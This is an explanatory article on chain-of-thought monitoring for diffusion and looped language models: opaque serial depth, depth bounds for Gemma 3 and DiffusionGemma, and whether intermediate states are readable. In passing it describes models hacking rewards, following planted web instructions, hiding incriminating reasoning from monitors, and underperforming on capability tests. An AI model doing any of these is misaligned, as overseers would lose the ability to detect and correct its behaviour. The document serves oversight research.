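# Monitoring the reasoning of diffusion and recurrent-depth language models

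## Chain-of-thought monitoring and two kinds of model that reason differently

Chain-of-thought monitoring oversees a language model by reading its written reasoning. Most current models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. On hard problems, these models usually write out their working, called the chain of thought (CoT), before answering or acting. A monitor is a person, a program or a second model that checks the CoT for a specified behaviour, such as cheating on a test or sabotaging code.

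A diffusion language model starts from a block of blank or random tokens and refines many positions at once over repeated passes. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped model, applies the same layers several times to its internal state before it produces a token. In both, work that an ordinary model would have to write down may happen where nobody can read it. How much of chain-of-thought monitoring still applies, and what else an overseer can inspect, varies considerably by design.

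### Why hard problems end up in writing

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made the standard case for monitoring. It describes an automated monitor that reads the CoT along with other relevant information and flags suspicious interactions. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. When models exploit a flaw in their reward or follow instructions planted in a web page, their reasoning often shows it, sometimes in words as explicit as "Let's hack".

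Training partly explains this openness. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for good final answers and don't score its reasoning, so a plan to misbehave would reduce the model's reward if it appeared in the answer but not if it appeared only in the CoT.

Nearly all frontier systems are transformers, and a transformer has to write out intermediate results as text when a computation needs more sequential steps than its layers can carry out in one pass. At each position in the text, a layer takes in vectors (lists of numbers) from the layer below, at that position and at earlier ones. Information can therefore move forward along the text and up through the layers, but never down. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of dependent steps can run through at most 60 of them, however long the prompt, unless something carries the result back to the first layer. Only the token that the model has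 just written does that, because it enters the first layer as input on the next pass. The text therefore serves as the model's memory for intermediate results.

This puts information into the tokens but does not make them readable. A model could in principle use "apple" to stand for "carry the one". Korbak and colleagues' second premise is that pretraining on human text gives models a strong "natural language prior", a tendency to use words roughly as people do. Together, the premises imply that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its CoT as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there.

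The first premise follows from the architecture. The second is an empirical assumption that further training could make false. Even if both hold, a model might write harmless-looking steps and do the incriminating reasoning inside its layers, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. When a task does not require it, monitoring relies on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning anyway. That tendency seems fairly hard to suppress. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) reported that models often fail to keep a piece of information out of their CoT even when instructed to.

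Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning describes the computation behind an answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a specified property of the model's behaviour from the material it is given. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests the two differently. In the faithfulness test, a predictor sees the model's answer and chain of thought on one question and must guess the model's answer to an altered version. In the monitorability test, an intervention changes the model's answer, and a monitor must detect that influence from the chain of thought alone.

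Korbak grants that CoT is not always faithful but thinks it may be faithful enough where it matters. He thinks researchers overstate the problem because they test on questions so easy that the model never needed its CoT. He is more concerned about architecture. Of the four threats to monitoring he lists, he says the most worrying is probably a move to models that reason in vectors, because the premise about architecture would no longer hold.

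### One sum, three models

The invented runs below show models calculating 17 × 6 − 45. A large model wouldn't need to write anything down to solve a problem this easy, but the example shows the mechanics.

An autoregressive model might write "17 × 6 = 102, 102 − 45 = 57" from left to right. It outputs the 102 and takes it back as input to its first layer before doing the subtraction. An observer can save the text and the probability the model gave each token and, with access to the model's internals, the vectors in every layer.

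A diffusion model sets aside a fixed block of positions, the canvas, and fills it over several passes, or denoising steps. Here is one way that could go, with dots for positions that are still blank:

| After pass | Canvas |
|---|---|
| 0 | · · · · · · · · · · · |
| 1 | 17 × 6 = · , · − 45 = · |
| 2 | 17 × 6 = · , · − 45 = 57 |
| 3 | 17 × 6 = 102 , 102 − 45 = 57 |

In this run the answer, 57, appears in an earlier draft than the intermediate product, 102. The design allows this because every position can draw on every other, including later ones. The finished text looks like ordinary working, but the written 102 cannot have helped to produce the 57. An observer who kept only the last row would take it for a record of how the model reached the answer, because only the earlier drafts show the order in which the numbers appeared.

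A recurrent-depth model turns the question into hidden vectors and runs them through the same block of layers, say eight times, feeding each round's output into the next. Then it writes "57". It may have computed the product in the third round and the difference in the sixth, or the computation may have had no such stages. The observer can save the vectors after each round, which gives eight snapshots with thousands of numbers per position, but the only text is the answer. Researchers have studied whether such snapshots contain recognisable steps, using Huginn-3.5B, an openly released looped model.

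The looped model's architecture does not force long reasoning to pass through written text. The model feeds the output of its repeated block back into the block as vectors, so extra rounds add sequential steps without producing any words. Researchers measure this capacity for hidden computation as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable point. Whether a diffusion model can also reason this way depends on what it passes from one denoising step to the next.

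### What passes between denoising steps

A diffusion language model learns by restoring corrupted text. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) describe how they do this with iLLaDA, a model from Renmin University of China and ByteDance. During training, they draw a ratio *t* at random between 0 and 1, mask each token with probability *t*, and train the model to predict the masked tokens from the visible ones. They divide the loss by *t* so that heavily masked examples don't count for more just because they have more masked tokens. To generate text, they append a block of masks to the prompt. The model predicts every masked position, and they keep its most confident predictions and leave the other positions masked for the next pass. Once the block is full, the model either stops or starts another block.

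In iLLaDA, only tokens pass between steps. The model discards its predictions for the remaining blanks, and the next pass recomputes them from the visible text. In the blog post *Uniform Diffusion Language Models*, ronaldyu points out that masked diffusion cannot change a token once it has generated it, which he considers a defect because the model cannot correct itself. This limitation is useful to an overseer, because the finished text, with a note of when each token appeared, is a complete record of what passed between steps.

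Uniform-state diffusion models start from random tokens instead of masks and may overwrite any position later. Their steps can also pass on only tokens, but the finished text doesn't include the tokens that were overwritten, so the overseer needs the drafts as well.

A plain sampler of this kind has no hidden memory. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, describes the canvas as state that is always fully observed, with no further context for the model to manipulate. At each step, the model therefore has to recompute much of what it computed in the previous one. Self-conditioning avoids some of this repeated work by giving the model its own previous prediction as an extra input. In DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, that prediction is one self-conditioning vector per position, so both tokens and vectors pass from one step to the next. Engels, McDougall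 and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, warn that this could let the model weigh several options for the same position with no sign of it in the CoT. They also test whether the vectors can be converted back into tokens.

Continuous diffusion models work on vectors and produce tokens only at the end. Training converts each token to a vector and adds random noise, which the model learns to remove a little at a time. A final operation, often just a search for the nearest vocabulary entry, turns the cleaned vectors into words. The canvas is still fully observed in Dieleman's sense, but the observer sees a grid of numbers. How much of it an observer can interpret depends on the variant. Some continuous models predict a probability for every vocabulary entry at every position, so an observer could print the leading candidates after each step. Others don't provide such a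 list because their vectors mix in a word's neighbours or represent a whole sentence or paragraph. Almost all continuous diffusion models also use self-conditioning.

Until recently, an overseer could have ignored this branch. Discrete methods displaced it after 2023, when Gulrajani and Hashimoto found one continuous model 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive baseline. Continuous models came back in 2026. Dieleman believes the main reason is that developers can compress them to run in very few steps. A model that finishes in one step leaves no intermediate drafts to inspect, but it also has much less room for a long hidden computation.

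### Tools for reading vectors

Where vectors carry the reasoning, the overseer has to translate them somehow, and two methods recur in the research on these models.

The logit lens applies the model's output stage to a vector from an earlier layer, loop or denoising step. That stage normally takes the last hidden vector, multiplies it by a large matrix to score each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. On the sum above, a researcher might apply the logit lens after the third loop and find "102" at the top of the list, which would be some evidence that the model had computed that number by then. A different result would be weaker evidence, because the method assumes that intermediate vectors encode information the same way as final ones, and it returns a ranked list of tokens for any vector, even one whose content has nothing to do with the next word.

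A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden vectors. She collects vectors from many runs, labels each run by whether it had the property of interest (a wrong answer, say, or reliance on a planted hint), and fits weights so that the weighted sum of a vector's entries is high for runs with the property and low for the rest. She then tests the probe on new runs. Unlike the logit lens, a probe can detect information that corresponds to no single token. However, it needs labelled examples and detects only the property in its labels. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vectors, but the model may not use it.

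Researchers usually score probes and other detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run with the property it is meant to detect than to a randomly chosen run without it. Suppose three runs with the property score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

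A high AUROC does not guarantee that a monitor is useful. If one run in 10,000 involves misbehaviour and the detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for each real case. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false positives can still be useful when it is easy to have the model try again.

### Where the designs stand in late 2026

Most leading systems are still autoregressive. Engels and colleagues described the frontier that way in June 2026, and The Decoder, in *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*, names GPT, Claude and Qwen as examples. The label does not rule out a looped model, which can also write one token at a time, and someone who sees only the output cannot tell how many times the layers ran.

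Diffusion models are now commercial products. The startup Inception released a reasoning model, Mercury 2, in February 2026. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports the company's figures of 1,009 tokens per second and 1.7 seconds for a complete response, against 23.4 seconds for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning on. Mercury 2.5 followed later in the year. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Inception's chief executive, Ermon, called it the largest diffusion language model ever trained, to the company's knowledge. By 20 October Inception had replaced it at the top of its range with Mercury 3, which has a context window of a million tokens, according to iXBT Live's *Inception представила Mercury 3*. Inception claims that Mercury 3 beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on agentic tasks, but TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette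 un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce* cautions that the numbers are the company's own and that these rivals are light, fast models. Even on Inception's account, then, diffusion models are competing a tier below the strongest systems.

The open models matter more for research, since outsiders can inspect their vectors. Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma in June 2026. It writes about four times as fast as the similarly sized Gemma 4 but, The Decoder reports, does worse on benchmarks of knowledge and code. iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, also has public weights. Its base version averages 63.9 on a set of standard benchmarks, against 63.3 for the 2024 autoregressive model Qwen2.5 7B. After instruction tuning, iLLaDA averages 67.1, well behind Qwen's 77.1. Nie and colleagues attribute much of that gap to iLLaDA's lack of reinforcement learning. That lack also makes iLLaDA a poor test of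 the case for CoT monitoring, which concerns models that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning.

Mercury's customers can see some of the intermediate state. *Streaming & Diffusion*, a page in Inception's documentation for Mercury 3, describes a "diffusing" option that streams the whole text at every denoising step. Inception already offered this option in early September 2026, before Mercury 2.5, and LiteLLM, a third-party tool for calling models, lists it in its Mercury 2 instructions as a setting for Inception's chat service. Inception presents the option as a visual effect, but a customer could save the drafts and compare them, much as in the table above. The stream consists of text, so it does not show any vectors that Mercury may pass between steps. Inception also does not specify whether the drafts include the model's reasoning or only its answer. LiteLLM lists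 a separate setting that returns a summary of the reasoning.

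## Opaque serial depth: measuring how much a model can compute unseen

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation between readable points in a model. In a diffusion model, it measures how much computation can separate one draft from the next, which a customer cannot tell from saved drafts alone. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, introduced the measure to make the case for CoT monitoring more exact. A developer can estimate a model's depth before training it.

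### Why written steps add power

The cap on a transformer's sequential steps limits it on some tasks but not others. It can add a million numbers in only 20 rounds, because it can add pairs of numbers in parallel in each round. It can't do the same for a calculation in which every step needs the previous answer, because those steps have to run one after another.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved how much writing a CoT helps transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision as the input length, *n*, grows. Without a CoT, such a transformer can solve only problems in the class AC0. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of *n*. Even deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd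 number of ones is outside this class. With *T* steps of CoT, the transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve, however deep that circuit is.

In the proof, the model computes one gate per step and writes down the result. To compute a later gate, it looks up the two values it needs in the text. Each written value re-enters at the bottom layer, so the model never needs more layers than a single gate requires. This fits an earlier finding that models gain nothing from printing a row of dots before they answer, since dots carry no intermediate results. The proof doesn't require the text to be readable, since the model writes only gate values.

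A chain whose number of steps grows only with the logarithm of *n* adds almost no power, because there are so few possible chains that a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little power, while a number proportional to the input's length adds more.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems of this kind. In one problem, the model read a list of ways to shuffle five objects and had to work out the combined shuffle. Without a CoT, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out the running result after each shuffle could solve it. A comparison group that received the running results as training targets but could not write them down did much worse, so the extra training information doesn't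 explain the difference. On addition modulo 7, which a transformer can do in parallel, shallow models in that comparison group could handle inputs of reasonable length.

The theorem has limits as an argument about real systems. It concerns what happens as inputs grow, so it does not establish when a particular 60-layer model must start writing out intermediate steps. The weights in the proof are constructed by hand, with a different transformer for each input length, and training might never produce them. For transformers whose precision grows with the input, the advantage also depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about circuits.

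### Counting operations instead of layers

To compare particular models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed a unit of serial depth. A designer could change the number of layers, the obvious measure, just by drawing the boundaries between them differently. For example, a normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, could count as its own layer or as part of another. Layers are also unequal, since an attention layer, in which each position collects information from other positions, involves more consecutive operations than a simple linear layer.

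They count operations in a circuit instead. A circuit is a diagram of a calculation in which numbers travel along wires to gates. Each gate performs one simple operation and sends its result onward, and the wires never form a loop. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Even with one processor per gate, the calculation would take time proportional to the depth, so depth measures the part that more parallel hardware can't shorten.

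The definition permits two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The other applies a piecewise analytic function to a single number, meaning a function made of pieces that can each be described locally by a power series. The usual functions inside a neural network meet this condition. Each gate adds 1 to the depth. All numbers have the same fixed number of bits, and a network that used far more bits than usual would need a separate assessment.

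Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition takes the shallowest. Write θ for a network's weights, *f*θ for the function it computes with them, and *S* for its number of parameters. Then:

Depth(*f*θ) is the length of the longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes *f*θ and has size polynomial in *S*.

"Polynomial in *S*" means that the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of *S*. Without this limit, one could replace any network with a table listing the right output for every possible input. Such a table is exponentially large, but its depth is only about the number of input variables, so even a network that ran for millions of steps could count as shallow.

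Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. A ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, follows each hidden layer.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
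| Total | | | | 9 |

In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the single input by a weight (1) and applies the ReLU (1). The four neurons work at the same time, so the layer contributes 2 to the depth, not 8. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by their weights in parallel (1), adds them in two pairs and then adds the two sums (2), and applies the ReLU (1), which contributes 4. The output does the same without the ReLU, which contributes 3. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

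Adding *k* numbers takes log₂ *k* rounds, rounded up, so widening a layer adds little depth. If both hidden layers had 1,024 neurons instead of four, each sum would take ten rounds instead of two, and the depth would rise from 9 to 25. Each further hidden layer of that width would add 12.

To calculate opaque serial depth, the analyst joins all of a model's passes into one circuit, connecting each output to the later inputs that use it. She then marks the nodes that an overseer can interpret, always including the prompt and the final output. From each marked node, she traces every path back to the next marked node and measures the depth of the computation between them. The greatest such depth is the model's opaque serial depth. In an ordinary autoregressive model with a readable CoT, every token is a marked node, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, however much the model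 writes.

### The bounds for Gemma 3

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is practically impossible, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's code already describes one such circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out this bound from the code of Gemma 3, Google DeepMind's family of open autoregressive models, and also wrote a program that calculates it automatically.

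| Model | Layers | Longest input (tokens) | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 32,768 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 128,000 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 128,000 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 128,000 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to a window of 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole input, which raises their depth to 181 each at full length. The layers' combined depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 = 4,442. Looking up the input token adds 19, and the final normalisation and output scores add 29, for a total of 4,490.

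Few of these operations resemble a step of reasoning. Five normalisations account for 82 of the 169 operations in an ordinary layer, and much of the rest is addition inside matrix multiplications. The bounds are more useful for comparing models. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep, and most of that increase in depth comes from its extra layers.

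The program's bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses shortcuts. For example, when a layer adds a constant to a sum, the program counts one more operation, whereas a person would include the constant in the sum at no extra depth. But the program takes seconds, while the hand calculation can take hours.

The program needs only an architecture, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues could also test an untrained model. They built a mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformer, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to a few of them. The model had 91 billion parameters, of which about 11 billion were active for any one token. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for it. The comparable figure for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token), is 11,268. They conclude that MoE models are likely shallower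 than dense ones. The likely reason is that experts in the same layer run in parallel, so a designer can add parameters without lengthening any path.

The comparison isn't very clean, because the MoE model has 28 layers and an input of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and an input of 128,000. The difference in input length hardly matters, since cutting Gemma's input to 512 tokens would lower the hand-calculated bound by only 128. The difference in layers matters a great deal, and MoE models don't need to have fewer layers. Engels and colleagues later used the same program and found the opposite pattern, with 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, an MoE model, and 13,750 for the larger, dense Gemma 4 31B. Some of that gap may come from how the program counts the operations that route tokens to experts, but the claim about MoE models is still at best a tendency.

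### How depth grows with the design

Growth rates are more informative than exact counts for designs that nobody has built at scale. Let *L* be the number of layers, *D* the number of entries in the vector at each position, and *T* the number of tokens in the whole sequence, of which *T*cot belong to the CoT. The notation O(·) means "at most some constant multiple of" the expression in brackets.

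In an autoregressive transformer, every token is readable, so an opaque path lasts for one pass at most. The last token has the longest path because the model computes it from the longest input. Within a layer, some operations sum across a vector's *D* entries, which takes O(log *D*) rounds. Attention also sums over as many as *T* tokens, which takes log₂ *T* rounds. One layer therefore has depth O(log *T* + log *D*). The *L* layers run one after another, so the whole pass has depth O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)).

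In a recurrent network, each layer keeps a running state, updates it at every token and passes the new state to the next position, with no readable text in between. An opaque path can move up to the next layer or right to the next token, but never down or back. It can move up at most *L* times and right at most *T* times, for at most *L* + *T* moves. Each move is an operation on vectors of size *D* and adds O(log *D*) to the depth, so the total is O((*L* + *T*) log *D*). The depth therefore grows linearly with the length of the text rather than logarithmically.

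In a continuous latent CoT, the model feeds the last hidden vector from one pass into the first layer of the next, without converting its intermediate thoughts into tokens. If an overseer cannot read those vectors, an opaque path can continue from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next and run through all the layers again at every step. The depth becomes O(*L* × *T*cot × (log *T* + log *D*)), which is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of thoughts, *T*cot. A looped model's depth is multiplied in a similar way, but by a fixed number.

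The table below evaluates each formula, without its unknown constant, for 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 entries and a sequence of 131,072 tokens, of which 10,000 are reasoning steps. The values are illustrative, and only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Design | Growth in opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer | O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)) | 1,740 |
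| Recurrent network | O((*L* + *T*) log *D*) | about 1.6 million |
| Continuous latent CoT, vectors unreadable | O(*L* × *T*cot × (log *T* + log *D*)) | about 17 million |
| Black-box memory | no bound in *L*, *T* and *D* | none |

Black-box memory is a store of activation vectors that persists from one query to the next. A model could read an entry, process it further, write it back, and repeat this in thousands of later conversations, so the computation behind a single entry could keep growing. Counting every use of the model or every write to the store would give an upper bound on opaque serial depth, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that bound to be too high to be reassuring.

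The rate for recurrent networks applies only when the chain of updates can't be shortened, and in some recurrent designs it can be. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a Redwood Research study, points out that two such families, Mamba and DeltaNets, have mathematically equivalent parallel forms. Operators normally run these models one token at a time, but the definition uses the shallowest equivalent circuit, so their opaque serial depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's.

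### Deciding which nodes are readable

All of these results depend on which nodes the analyst marks as interpretable. A text diffusion model that passes only tokens between denoising steps has the depth of a single pass if its drafts count as readable, and that depth multiplied by the number of steps if they don't. For DiffusionGemma, Engels and colleagues' bound is 23,571 if the drafts count as readable and 608,016 if they don't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that no precise definition of interpretability exists to settle such cases, and they propose two tests.

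The first is whether an overseer can answer questions from the node. Experimenters set up runs about which they already know some fact, give a reader the node's contents, and measure how often the reader recovers the fact. The fact might be whether someone altered the prompt, which steps led to a correct answer, or a property of the final response. The reader should ideally be a person but is usually another language model. Even a fully readable node can fail if it never contained the answer. A stress test reduces this problem by using tasks that the model can do only with its CoT, so the CoT must contain the relevant information. Experimenters then search for prompts that make the model do the task while hiding it from the monitor. In the experiments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, models struggled to do both.

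The second test looks at what training rewarded. It extends the "natural language prior" from the CoT to any node that training pushed to imitate human writing or to satisfy human raters. The more training also rewarded the node for something else, the weaker the case that people can read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rank six kinds of node on this basis, from most to least interpretable:

1. the CoT of a model with only pretraining and instruction tuning
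2. the intermediate drafts of a text diffusion model
3. the CoT of a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning
4. a CoT made of probability-weighted mixtures of tokens
5. continuous latent thoughts
6. ordinary activations inside a transformer

The argument for ranking diffusion drafts above the reasoning of today's leading models is that diffusion training usually applies one denoising step to corrupted text and compares the result with the original, so it doesn't reward a draft for helping the next step. Reinforcement learning, however, rewards a CoT for being useful to the model. The drafts would lose this advantage if diffusion training ran several steps before scoring the result, or added reinforcement learning.

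If the training history leaves doubt, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a paraphrase check. An experimenter rewords the node's contents without changing their meaning, feeds them back and measures performance. A drop suggests the model was using something in the text that people don't see. Unfamiliar wording can hurt performance by itself, so the experimenter should first train the model briefly on both versions.

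Other researchers apply similar reasoning and get different answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count token mixtures as interpretable because the model's training is unchanged and the mixtures consist of ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues, who replace the case-by-case judgement with fixed rules, count them as opaque because the model never saw them in pretraining. For a model that takes 1,000 reasoning steps, this disagreement changes the opaque serial depth by a factor of 1,000. For diffusion models, Sheffield and colleagues count drafts that consist only of tokens as interpretable, but suspect that these drafts will be much harder to follow than an ordinary CoT.

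Reading every node would still not explain how the model got from one to the next. If a diffusion model's first draft contains "The answer is 8" and its second contains "The answer is 7", the overseer can see that the best guess changed but not why. A conventional CoT often explains such changes, because it imitates the way people write out their reasoning. Opaque serial depth doesn't measure whether the steps are explained, so two models with the same depth can differ in how much an overseer understands.

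### Weaknesses of the number itself

A low upper bound rules out a longer opaque path, but a high one may only mean that nobody has found a better circuit. Sheffield and colleagues lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from an earlier 4,490 to 1,954, partly by doing much of the normalisation in parallel with other work and merging consecutive operations into single gates. Part of the improvement also comes from a different definition, which allows any function of two 32-bit values as a gate, since they see no good reason to restrict gates to associative operations. Because the figure depends so much on the gates and the analyst's effort, they recommend reporting the depth of a secret architecture as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way.

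They also object to the limit on circuit size. "Polynomial in *S*" is meaningful only for a family of networks with growing *S*. For one network with a fixed number of parameters, any finite size is within some polynomial bound. Sheffield and colleagues instead use a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are concerned that circuits other than lookup tables might also make a serial computation look shallow, and suggest that practical decisions consider only circuits that experts judge reasonable.

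Even a good circuit can have a long path that does very little computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, normalises a small table of numbers by repeated rescaling, twice in each of its 61 layers. Each normalisation adds 100 to Sheffield and colleagues' count, for a total of 12,200, which is more than the hand-calculated bound for all of Gemma 3 27B. Yet each normalisation starts from only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it leaves little room for hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

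The bounds also depend only on the architecture, not on what a trained model does with it, so an untrained network with random weights gets the same bound as a trained one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do have a theoretical reason to expect a limit on hidden planning: under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. But this result again applies to inputs of growing size, and a harmful plan might be short enough to fit into one pass.

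A more direct approach is to test what models can do when they have to answer without a CoT. Sheffield and colleagues favour such tests but think they cannot replace measuring depth. A model may perform below its ability, whether or not it does so deliberately, and heavy fine-tuning to draw out its best performance may teach it something new. Developers also cannot test a model that is still being designed, which is when its architecture is easiest to change.

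## DiffusionGemma: can the states between denoising steps be read?

DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is close to an ordinary model's if an overseer can read what passes from one denoising step to the next, and many times larger if not. Engels and colleagues treat this as a question of variable transparency, which is whether people can understand snapshots of the model's computational state. They distinguish it from algorithmic transparency, which is whether people can use the snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. Opaque serial depth depends only on variable transparency.

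### What happens in one denoising step

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining an autoregressive model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, to repair corrupted text. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the retraining used less than 10% as many tokens as the original training. The model fills a 256-token canvas in at most 48 denoising steps, choosing each token from a vocabulary of about 262,000.

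Before the first step, the model processes the prompt once and stores the resulting activations for later steps to consult. The canvas starts as 256 random tokens. Alongside it the model keeps a self-conditioning matrix, S, with one vector per position, and all its entries start at zero. As Engels and colleagues describe it, each denoising step then goes like this:

1. A small network transforms each self-conditioning vector, and the model adds the result to the vector for the token now at that position.
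2. The combined vectors pass through the transformer's layers, where each position can draw on the prompt and on every other position in the canvas. The output is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
3. The sampler, the program that turns these scores into text, divides the logits by a temperature that falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4 over the 48 possible steps. The softmax function converts the results into probabilities.
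4. The model computes the next self-conditioning matrix as S = softmax(logits) × W_E, using the temperature-adjusted logits. W_E is the embedding matrix, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary.
5. The sampler draws a candidate token at each position, keeps the candidates at positions with little uncertainty and replaces the others with random tokens.

Suppose the canvas contains "17 × 6 =" followed by a gap, and only three tokens have any real chance of filling it. The logits here are invented:

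| Token | Logit | Probability at temperature 0.8 | Probability at temperature 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 2 | 73.1% | 91.8% |
| 112 | 1 | 20.9% | 7.5% |
| 92 | 0 | 6.0% | 0.6% |

At a temperature of 0.8, the self-conditioning vector for the gap is 0.731 times the vector for "102", plus 0.209 times the vector for "112", plus 0.060 times the vector for "92". At a temperature of 0.4, the same logits give almost the vector for "102" alone.

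The rule for keeping tokens uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The sampler ranks the positions from lowest to highest entropy and keeps as many as it can, as long as their entropies, excluding the largest, add up to no more than 0.1. If five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.4 and 2.0, it keeps the first four, because 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.09. Keeping the fifth would bring the sum to 0.49, so the sampler puts a random token there instead. It applies the rule again at every step, so it can overwrite a token it kept earlier.

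These random replacements limit what an overseer can learn from the drafts. If the model is too uncertain about what follows "17 × 6 =", the next draft might contain a random token such as "giraffe", while the self-conditioning vector still holds the 73% probability for "102". An overseer who logged only the draft tokens would therefore learn least about the positions where the model was undecided.

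The sampler draws the candidates independently, so if two neighbouring positions could hold either "ice cream" or "apple pie", it might produce "ice pie". To help avoid such mismatches, the self-conditioning vectors give the next step the probabilities behind each choice, and the entropy rule limits how many uncertain tokens the sampler accepts at once.

Sampling stops early when the entropy is low and the predictions have settled. The most probable token at each position becomes the final text. If the answer doesn't fit on one canvas, the model appends the finished canvas to the prompt as ordinary tokens and starts a new one with random tokens and a zero matrix, so no self-conditioning vector carries over between canvases.

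### Two depth figures and the steps between them

Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth for inputs of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Bound | Multiple of Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states opaque, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The 28.6 is a worst case, since most canvases need far fewer than 48 steps. Google's guidance for running the model gives 12 to 16 steps as typical, which puts the usual multiple at about 8 to 10. Engels and colleagues don't report this range. It is calculated from their published bounds, assuming that every step after the first adds the same depth. Those 47 steps add 608,016 − 23,571 = 584,445, or 12,435 each. A canvas that takes 12 steps therefore has a bound of 23,571 + 11 × 12,435 = 160,356, which is 7.6 times Gemma's. With 16 steps the bound is 210,096,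 or 9.9 times Gemma's.

The exact multiple is uncertain. Multiplying by the number of steps would make it 12 to 16 times for a typical canvas. The difference may come partly from the program counting a sort that groups tokens by expert, although the sort adds nothing to the depth of the underlying calculation. A safety guarantee still has to assume 48 steps, because a difficult canvas may use all of them. An operator who wanted to rely on a smaller number would have to lower the maximum.

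DiffusionGemma's design and training history don't settle which bound applies. Its self-conditioning vectors are mixtures of tokens, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues disagree with Sheffield and colleagues about such mixtures. Even the more favourable view relied partly on the model's training being unchanged, but Google DeepMind trained DiffusionGemma to use the mixtures, through an added network of 7.8 million parameters.

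Training also gives less reason to trust DiffusionGemma's drafts than those of diffusion models in general. After a first stage that scored single denoising steps, Google DeepMind trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded good final text and also reduced the number of steps. This could favour intermediate states that lead to a good answer quickly, whether or not people can read them. Experiments are needed to find out whether the drafts can be trusted.

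### How much of the state the model needs

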